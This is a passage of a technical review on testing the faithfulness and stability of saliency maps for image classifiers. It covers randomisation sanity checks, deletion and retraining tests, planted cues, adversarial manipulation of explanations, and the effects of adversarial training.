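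On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's regions overlapped better with the areas radiologists had marked (0.263) than those of Grad-CAM (0.060) or the best other method (0.181). This shows that the maps are useful for finding disease, but a network may have relied on something the radiologists did not mark.

Removal is also an imperfect test, because setting many feature maps to zero can give the later layers combinations of values they never received in training. The changed prediction may partly reflect this unfamiliar input. Testing thousands of units one by one also takes a lot of computation, while a single backward pass ranks them all. The two approaches work well together. Leino and colleagues, for example, ranked units in VGG16 by their derivatives and then switched them off to check the ranking.

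## Testing whether the maps are faithful

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network's output depends on. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, expect a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Nobody knows which regions those are in a large network, so researchers have no correct map to compare with and instead test consequences of faithfulness. For example, the map should change when the network changes, and the output should change when the marked pixels are removed.

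Faithfulness tests matter because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different quantities, but a user still has to decide which map to rely on.

### Plausible maps and well-placed maps

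A map is plausible if people find it convincing, and it localises well if it overlaps the object or the diseased area. A faithful map need not be plausible or localise well, as the example of the hospital's stamp on an X-ray showed.

Many studies of "explanation quality" measure only localisation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters. It tested five kinds of map, including the plain gradient, on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of pet photographs, all with hand-marked regions. In most comparisons, the larger networks' maps overlapped the marked regions no better than the smaller networks' maps did.

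Some networks predicted well even though their maps had a localisation precision near zero. Either the maps missed what the networks used, or the networks used something outside the marked region, and overlap alone doesn't show which. Small regions also make low scores likely. In one of the X-ray sets, the marked area covers 1.4 percent of the picture on average, so a random map would have only about 1.4 percent of its brightest pixels inside that area.

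Cedro and Chlebus also found that pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve the maps' overlap with the marked regions. A change that improves results on one test may therefore not improve them on another.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this as follows:

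1. Compute the map of a picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A second test used a new network, trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a normally trained network, the maps can't be showing what connects the pictures to their correct labels.

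The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights of an Inception v3 network were random. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps of handwritten digits changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to multiplying by the picture. Suppose the small network's last-layer weights for S change from 3 and 1 to −1 and 2. The gradient changes from (1, 4, −3, 0) to (2, 1, 1, 0), and gradient times input changes from (1, 8, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0, 0). Pixel 3 is black, so its product is zero whatever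 the weights are.

Even the plain gradient can show outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. Take the arbitrary filter (2, −1) and the row of pixels 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200. The convolution gives 10, 10, −180, 200, 200, so only the middle ReLU is off, and the gradient is (2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1). Apart from the two ends of the row, the gradient is 1 in the flat areas, and −1 and 2 on either side of the step. The step stands out because the ReLU there is off while its neighbours are on. A recognisable outline is therefore weak evidence that a map shows something the network has learned.

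Researchers soon used the tests to choose a saliency method. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, picked the plain gradient and SmoothGrad because variants of the gradient had passed them. The weight test is still a routine check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between its maps before and after the weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model uses. Low correlation is not enough to show this, because a map of fresh random noise would also change completely.

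### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the task as well as the method. An image from the MNIST dataset contains only a digit, so a map for a random network may highlight the digit simply because nothing else is there. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can be similar even if the method is faithful.

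They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the object from one group, which included the espresso. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77 percent accuracy and compared its maps with those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. This result means that guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 doesn't show that its maps are generally independent of what the network has learned.

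Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye from examples, which is a weakness, although they knew which photograph the map should mark. They also conclude that if both methods can pass the test, it may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. One of the scores from 2018, the structural similarity index, multiplies a comparison of the two maps' average brightness by

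(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues prove that no map with a non-negative covariance can do better on average. Plain gradients of deep networks are noisy, so noise may account for part of their success in the test.

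Their other objection is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, pixel 4 in the small network doesn't affect either hidden value, a or b, so it can't affect the score, whatever weights the last layer has. A map that gave it a new value after randomisation would be wrong.

Strongly active hidden units also tend to remain important when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups of hidden units are the same size, and every activation in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second. The theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that, with random weights, if the first group's contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most about 3 percent. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's original behaviour. When the researchers randomised a layer of a ResNet-34, its scores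 for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

The test's result also depends on whether the map keeps the sign of the values. If the last layer's weights for S become −3 and −1, the gradient changes to (−1, −4, 3, 0), and its correlation with the original is −1. The absolute values stay at (1, 4, 3, 0), so a map of them fails the test. That map is still accurate, because the network is sensitive to the same pixels by the same amounts. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that Integrated Gradients passes when one compares signed maps.

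Tests by Binder and colleagues partly reversed the ranking from 2018. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. However, several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP. Blurring is also an imperfect test, because a method that merely finds the main object can do well. Blurring that object lowers the probability of almost any class it might belong to.

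Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check. A map that doesn't change when the weights are randomised can't help with debugging the network, but a map that passes may still mark the wrong pixels. The 2018 claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model is too strong in light of the later work, though the original warning against judging maps by their appearance still holds.

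### Deleting and inserting pixels

Insertion and deletion scores test a map more directly by changing the picture. Herdt and colleagues used them for hidden-layer maps. Deletion removes pixels from the full picture, and insertion restores them to an empty or blurred one, both starting with the highest-ranked pixels. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed or restored.

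Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can determine which method performs best. The table shows the small network's score S after each deletion, from the full picture to the last pixel. Gradient times input ranks pixels 3 and 4 equally, so the left one is deleted first here.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | S if deleted pixels become 0 | S if deleted pixels become 2 |
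|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 9, 4, 4, 1, 0 | 9, 9, 7, 7, 4 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 9, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 9, 9, 10, 7, 4 |

Gradient times input has the lower, and therefore better, average when deleted pixels are replaced with black (3.0 against 3.6 for the plain gradient), but the plain gradient has the lower average when they are replaced with white (7.2 against 7.8). Deleting pixel 3, which is already black, lowers the score only when the replacement is white.

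Poolpol and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 with a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The network classified 57 percent of the 116 test scans correctly. The table gives some of their deletion scores, for which lower is better. The last column uses attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation so that it needs no replacement value.

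| Ranking | Replaced by a value far below the normal range | Replaced by the scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across layers. It and Grad-CAM each rank first in one of the first two columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in order could be due to chance. With the extreme replacement value, all the methods did about as well as random deletion, probably because the strange patches disrupted the network wherever they appeared. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM also beat HiResCAM, whereas HiResCAM had better deletion scores in the brain-scan study by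 Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues.

The study did not include the plain gradient, and convolutional networks have no attention to mask, so their users still have to choose a replacement. The choice may matter less in other settings. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found the same trends with every replacement they tried, including black, blurred and noisy ones.

Despite these problems, insertion and deletion remain the usual tests of faithfulness. Some methods now search for the regions that give the best scores. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a picture into 64 regions, run the network on many combinations of them and keep those that best preserve the output. In one example with a model that answers questions about pictures, their search raised the insertion score from 0.772 to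 0.889.

A high score is less informative for such a method than for a gradient map, because the search optimises much the same quantity that the test measures. The score does show that the selected regions are enough to produce the output when the rest of the picture has the chosen replacement. In the original picture, however, the network may also have relied on other regions that supplied the same evidence.

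### Deleting and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are deleted comes from the altered pictures being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures classified only 0.5 percent of the altered ones correctly. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for normal pictures. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information, though the first network couldn't use it.

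Their test, called ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat the training five times.

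A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. An artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, shows why retraining helps. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which wrongly suggested a good order, but with retraining it stayed level until the useless features were gone.

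The table shows the accuracy after removing 90 percent of the pixels. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that does not use any information about the network.

| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random choice | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
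| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient, signed | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation, signed | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

The plain gradient did worse than random choice on all three datasets. Later papers often repeat this result without mentioning that the ranking used the signed gradient. A signed ranking puts the pixels with the most negative derivatives last, although the network is very sensitive to them. In the small network, it would remove pixel 3 last, even though pixel 3 has the second-largest value in the saliency map. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients first, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the plain gradient did only slightly better than random choice. The squared result is fairer to the map that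 Simonyan and colleagues defined, because that map uses absolute values.

Ordinary SmoothGrad, again with the gradients' signs kept, did even worse than the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.0 percent after 90 percent of the pixels were removed. Squaring each noisy gradient before averaging made the method do better than the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues noticed that this version seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image, but they could not explain why it did so well.

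Later work suggests that part of the explanation is the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, by Song, Cha and Seo (2023), compares removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total size, neither of which is chosen using a network. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 71 percent when half of each picture was removed as scattered pixels, but 28 percent when half was removed as a rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from neighbours of similar colour, but a bird's missing head is not.

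Blurring a map makes the removed area more compact. Song and colleagues blurred nine kinds of map or baseline on three datasets and removed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. With ROAD, a later variant of the test meant to reduce such distortions, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the same effect for one method on CIFAR-10.

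A blur that uses only the finished map can't add information about the network, because processing a signal can't increase what it reveals about its source (the data processing inequality). Song and colleagues give an example in which the map loses all such information and still scores better. Each picture has two pixels, which are 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Depending on the model, the map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher, so removing the top pixel destroys the label only half the time. If a fixed map that always ranks the first pixel higher replaces every map, removing the top pixel always destroys the label. This is the best possible score, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

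A better score after blurring is not always misleading, because blurring can make a noisy map easier to use, just as averaging does for noisy measurements. But the example shows a limit of retraining in general, which is that the test evaluates a new network instead of the one that produced the map. If the original network relied on dogs' noses and a faithful map marked them, the new network could learn to use the ears and lose no accuracy. A good ROAR score establishes that the removed pixels contained information about the class that was hard to replace, but not that the original network used it.

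Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the test to check the ranking itself. They trained one network on pictures that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on pictures that kept only the lowest-ranked ones, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference should be positive for a good ranking and is zero on average for a random one. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, which avoids the problem with signs.

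For a small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive at every level of removal. For some other normally trained networks, the ranking failed badly. It did well more consistently for networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the picture. This variation between networks counts against any general verdict on the plain gradient.

### Planting a known cue

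When there is no correct map to compare against, researchers can build a dataset in which they know where the evidence is. Shah and colleagues made each picture by stacking two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains the same square with two diagonals for every class.

The gradients of a normally trained ResNet-18 highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map marks places where the evidence appears in other images from the dataset. They also proved that feature leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, for networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. These results are a strong reason not to assume that a bright region is where the network found its evidence.

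Most people who look at a saliency map want to know about the evidence in the picture, but the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the picture. The network has learned to detect digits in both places, so adding faint strokes to the block with the square might well change the score. One could therefore argue that the gradient is correct and that the mistake is to interpret it as evidence already present.

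The result seems to conflict with Yona and Greenfeld's experiment on side-by-side photographs, where the plain gradient marked only the relevant photograph. Their network was a pretrained ResNet-18 rather than one trained on digits, and the distracting photographs showed real objects that it had to learn to ignore. Neither experiment shows how often leakage occurs in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Finding a planted cue shows that a method can find that kind of cue in that network, but natural cues may be less compact or may overlap with the object.

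### Finding an error nobody expects

Planted cues also allow tests with people. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who looked at saliency maps did barely better than chance, even though they knew the answer was either the object or the caption.

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on artificial signals in the pictures, then tested whether several kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, would reveal the signals to someone who did not know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also suggested that networks relied on such a signal when they did not.

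A saliency map shows where a cue is but not what it is, so a faithful map can still fail to reveal an error. For example, if a network relies on the background's blur, a faithful map would highlight the background, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that the network recognises grass. But a person who already suspects a particular cue can check whether the map marks it, then remove the cue and run the network again.

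### Which question the map should answer

Whether a map is faithful also depends on what it is supposed to explain. Elisha and colleagues argue that users often want a comparison, and that they may be asking about a broad group rather than a single class. They distinguish explanations along these two lines:

| | No comparison | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single class | Why a husky? | Why a husky and not a Shih Tzu? |
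| Group of classes | Why a dog? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Fur might be a good answer to "Why a dog?", but it doesn't help answer "Why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?" unless its pattern differs between the breeds. These categories are a reasonable proposal, but Elisha and colleagues derive them from earlier writing about explanation, not from measurements of what users ask.

In the small network, the result of a deletion test depends on the question being asked. Pixel 1 raises S and T equally, so deleting it would lower the score S but leave the probability unchanged. A map that marks pixel 1 is therefore faithful to the question "Why is S so high?" but not to "Why S and not T?"

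Elisha and colleagues therefore propose new deletion scores for each type of question. For a map that explains why the network chose class B over class A, they remove the highest-ranked pixels and track the probability of A minus the probability of B. A faster rise in this difference indicates a better map. Ordinary deletion tracks only the probability of B, so it can't show whether the removed pixels favoured B over A in particular or over all the other classes.

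Differences in whether maps are class-specific can distort a comparison between methods. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM produced a separate map for each class, while some transformer maps used only the attention weights and were the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues removed Grad-CAM's advantage by averaging its maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking. Two of the attention-only maps scored 0.407 and 0.413, worse than the normal Grad-CAM maps but better than the averaged ones.

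## How stable the maps are, and how training changes them

Deletion tests change the picture and check whether the output changes as the map predicts. Other researchers alter the picture or the network while keeping the output nearly the same, and often find that the map changes anyway.

### Small changes to the picture

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. Each of 300 steps altered the photograph in the direction that changed its saliency map most. From the versions that kept the original predicted class, they then chose the one with the most different map. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a lorry to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the photograph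 as a lorry.

Even random changes of 8 levels per pixel pushed, on average, more than 70 percent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels out of the top 1,000, whether the map came from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. But the overall shape of the maps changed little, which is a reason to read regions rather than single pixels. The deliberate changes altered the maps far more, though they affected Integrated Gradients the least.

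Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map of one picture imitate a target map, such as that of a different photograph. They searched for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, g is the list of the network's outputs and γ sets how strongly the search protects those outputs. They tested six methods, including the plain gradient, on 100 pictures each with VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001, so a change in the network's confidence can't explain the new maps. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

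The small network shows how this can happen. As in the earlier example of darkening pixel 2, max pooling switches to a different step from bright to dark when that pixel falls below 0.5. In the picture (1, 0.51, 0, 1), a change of 0.02 is therefore enough to change the map:

| Pixel 2 | S | T | Probability of S | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3.04 | 2.02 | 0.735 | (1, 4, 3, 0) |
| 0.49 | 3.02 | 2.00 | 0.735 | (4, 2, 0, 0) |

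### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. All pictures with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function rounds off the kinks:

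softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU that is almost a ReLU when its parameter β is large and bends gently when β is small. "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that in softplus networks the gradient, scaled to length 1, changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along a surface of constant network output, where C depends on the weights. The bound grows with β, so it gives no guarantee for a true ReLU network.

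Their remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network that uses softplus units with a β of about 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate directly. They proved that, for a network with a single ReLU, the softplus map equals the SmoothGrad map with a particular kind of noise. Computing the softplus map takes only one forward and one backward pass.

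The smoothed map describes the softplus copy, though, not the network that made the prediction. Softplus also wouldn't help in the small network, where the jump comes from max pooling. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of a picture, does help there. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it gives about (2.4, 1.2, −1.6, 0) for the brighter picture and (2.6, 0.8, −1.4, 0) for the darker one.

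Ghorbani and colleagues add that pictures have many pixels, so many tiny changes can add up. They consider a model S = q(w · x), where q is a curved function. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · x changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, that sum is 388. But this model's gradient is always a multiple of w, so all its entries change by the same factor and the rescaled map stays the same. This explains why the gradient's size is fragile, but its pattern can change only in a more complicated network.

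### Does unstable mean unreliable?

Suppose a doctor uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, and an invisible change to the scan would have moved the bright spot elsewhere. The argument against trusting the map goes like this:

1. The two scans look the same, and the network gives them the same output.
2. The network therefore has the same basis for both outputs.
3. The maps mark different pixels.
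4. At least one map therefore misrepresents that basis.

Ghorbani and colleagues reply to this themselves. A gradient map measures how the score responds to tiny changes in a given picture, and it does this correctly for both scans, so the fragility is in the network. The claim about a shared basis can also be false, as in the small network, where the step that determines the score moves from pixels 2 and 3 to pixels 1 and 2.

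I think the reply successfully defends the calculation, but not the way most people use the map. The doctor wants to know which tissue matters to the diagnosis, which involves much larger changes than the invisible one. With pixel 2 at 0.51, the map implies that brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises S by 0.1, but S actually rises by 0.34 because the other step takes over. Both maps in the table are exact, but they are poor guides to the effect of a change as large as 0.1.

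Instability is a sign that a saliency map holds only for small changes to the input. But a stable map can still be wrong. For example, a map that always marks the centre of the image is perfectly stable, even when the network relies on other parts of the image.

### Changing the network instead

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained the network without changing the pictures. Their motivating example is a developer who finds that a model depends on race and, instead of fixing it, adjusts the weights until the explanation no longer shows that dependence. They added a penalty to the usual training loss. One such penalty is small when the map highlights the picture's outer frame.

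The table shows how often this moved the map to the frame, over 10,000 validation pictures. All the maps come from late layers, and the retraining never targeted the gradient map.

| Retrained to change | Map tested | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| LRP | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
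| LRP | Gradient | 66.8% | 81.1% | 88.2% |

The researchers' manipulations lowered the share of pictures classified correctly by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. The researchers also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in composite pictures that contained both. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95 percent of test pictures for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. The evidence for this claim is stronger for altered pictures than for altered networks.

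The new map would be right if the retrained network really did depend on the frame. Heo and colleagues tested for this kind of change in a DenseNet121 retrained to hide the pixels that Grad-CAM had originally ranked highest. Removing pixels in the original map's order affected the old and new networks almost equally, while removing them in the new map's order had less effect than removing random pixels. The network therefore still depended on much the same parts of the picture, but the map no longer showed them. This is a more serious problem than an unstable gradient, although the test covered only one network and one saliency method, Grad-CAM.

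*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such manipulation is possible. Real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and training doesn't determine how the output changes in directions that lead out of that part. In the paper's example, a bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender seem not to matter.

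Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, gives some protection against retraining meant to distort the maps. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to distort its plain gradient maps, the SmoothGrad maps didn't look convincingly wrong until top-5 accuracy had fallen by about 10 percent.

### Shifting every picture by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, designed a test in which nothing about the decision changes. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift, a unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w · m. The two networks f_1 and f_2 then satisfy

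f_2(x + m) = f_1(x) for every x

Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

∇f_2(x + m) = ∇f_1(x)

The plain gradient map is therefore the same for both networks, as the experiment confirmed. The gradient-times-input map differed between them because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values.

In the small network, subtracting 2 from each pixel turns the picture (1, 2, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −2, −1). Filter A needs no new bias because its weights sum to zero, and filter B gets a bias of 4. The gradient is still (1, 4, −3, 0), but gradient times input changes from (1, 8, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 6, 0). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also changes, because zero represented black before the shift and represents the brightest value after it. The result is now the same as with a bright baseline in the original network.

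Shifting the baseline along with the pictures solves the problem. Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a uniform image of the lowest pixel value in the shifted data. It failed when they added a chequered pattern to every picture instead of a uniform shift, because a uniform baseline doesn't contain the pattern. Using x′ + m as the baseline would pass in both cases, since the difference between picture and baseline would stay the same. The failure therefore comes from the choice of baseline rather than the integration, but in gradient times input that choice is implicit, so a user may not notice it.

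The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes the plain gradient among the methods whose explanations changed in this experiment. The original paper reports that the gradient's explanations did not change, which is consistent with the chapter's own statement that both networks have the same gradient.

Kindermans and colleagues attribute the plain gradient's success to the networks' identical weights, and expect it to fail for networks that have different weights but give the same predictions for every input. This claim is questionable because plain gradients satisfy implementation invariance, so the weights don't need to be equal. The claim is correct only if the networks' predictions match but the scores being differentiated do not, as with the score shifts described earlier.

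### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

Adversarial training is a defence against tiny malicious changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. At each training step, the program searches for the change δ that raises the loss L most without changing any pixel by more than ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. The plain gradient maps of networks trained this way usually have less scattered noise.

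The simplest follows from the training objective. For small ε, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which raises the loss to about

L(x) + ε Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like normal training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. This penalty grows at the same rate whether a derivative is small or large, so it can push many derivatives close to zero. But it applies to the gradient of the loss, and doesn't directly restrict a function that adds the same amount to every class score.

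Zhang and Zhu propose that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape and less on texture, which would explain why their maps follow the outlines of objects. They tested this on pictures repainted by a style-transfer program, which destroyed most of the texture but kept the shapes. The table shows each network's accuracy on repainted pictures whose originals it had classified correctly. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on normal pictures, so the table includes an undertrained network as a control.

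| ResNet-18 | Caltech-256 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| Undertrained | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial training, nine versions | 19.8–22.5% | 15.1–21.1% |

This is decent evidence that adversarial training reduces dependence on texture, especially on Tiny ImageNet. It doesn't establish that the reduced dependence makes the maps cleaner, because a penalty on derivatives could produce both effects.

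The analysis by Anders and colleagues suggests another possibility, which they did not test. Adversarial changes can lead away from real pictures, so training on them would constrain the gradient in directions that normal training ignores.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, point to curvature instead. For a single-layer model q(w · x), they show that the gradient changes between two pictures by at most the product of the largest second derivative of q, ‖w‖² and the distance between the pictures. As in Ghorbani and colleagues' similar example, the bound concerns only the size of the gradient. They also cite work by Etmann and colleagues that links robustness to how closely the gradient aligns with the picture.

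### Adding smoothing inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a smoothing block after the first stage of the network. The block blurs each feature map with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. They compared three kinds of network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet).

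The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity, from 0 when all pixels have equal values to 1 when only one pixel is nonzero. Relative output stability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, for the worst nearby picture with the same predicted class. A lower value means a more stable map.

| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
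|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
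| ImageNette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing improved output stability compared with adversarial training alone, but by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the normal network had the best value on all three datasets. When the researchers added random noise to the pictures, however, the maps of normal networks changed most, those of adversarially trained networks less, and those of smoothed networks least.

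The disagreement may come partly from how output stability is calculated. It divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original value, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100 percent, and sparse maps have many values near zero. The measure also divides by the change in the scores, which adversarial training makes smaller. Either effect could make a map look unstable when it has barely changed.

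The smoothed network misclassified a third of the ImageNette pictures, compared with about 4 percent for the normal one. But smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 1.6 to 13.5 percent. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much larger, from 4.8 to 53.9 percent.

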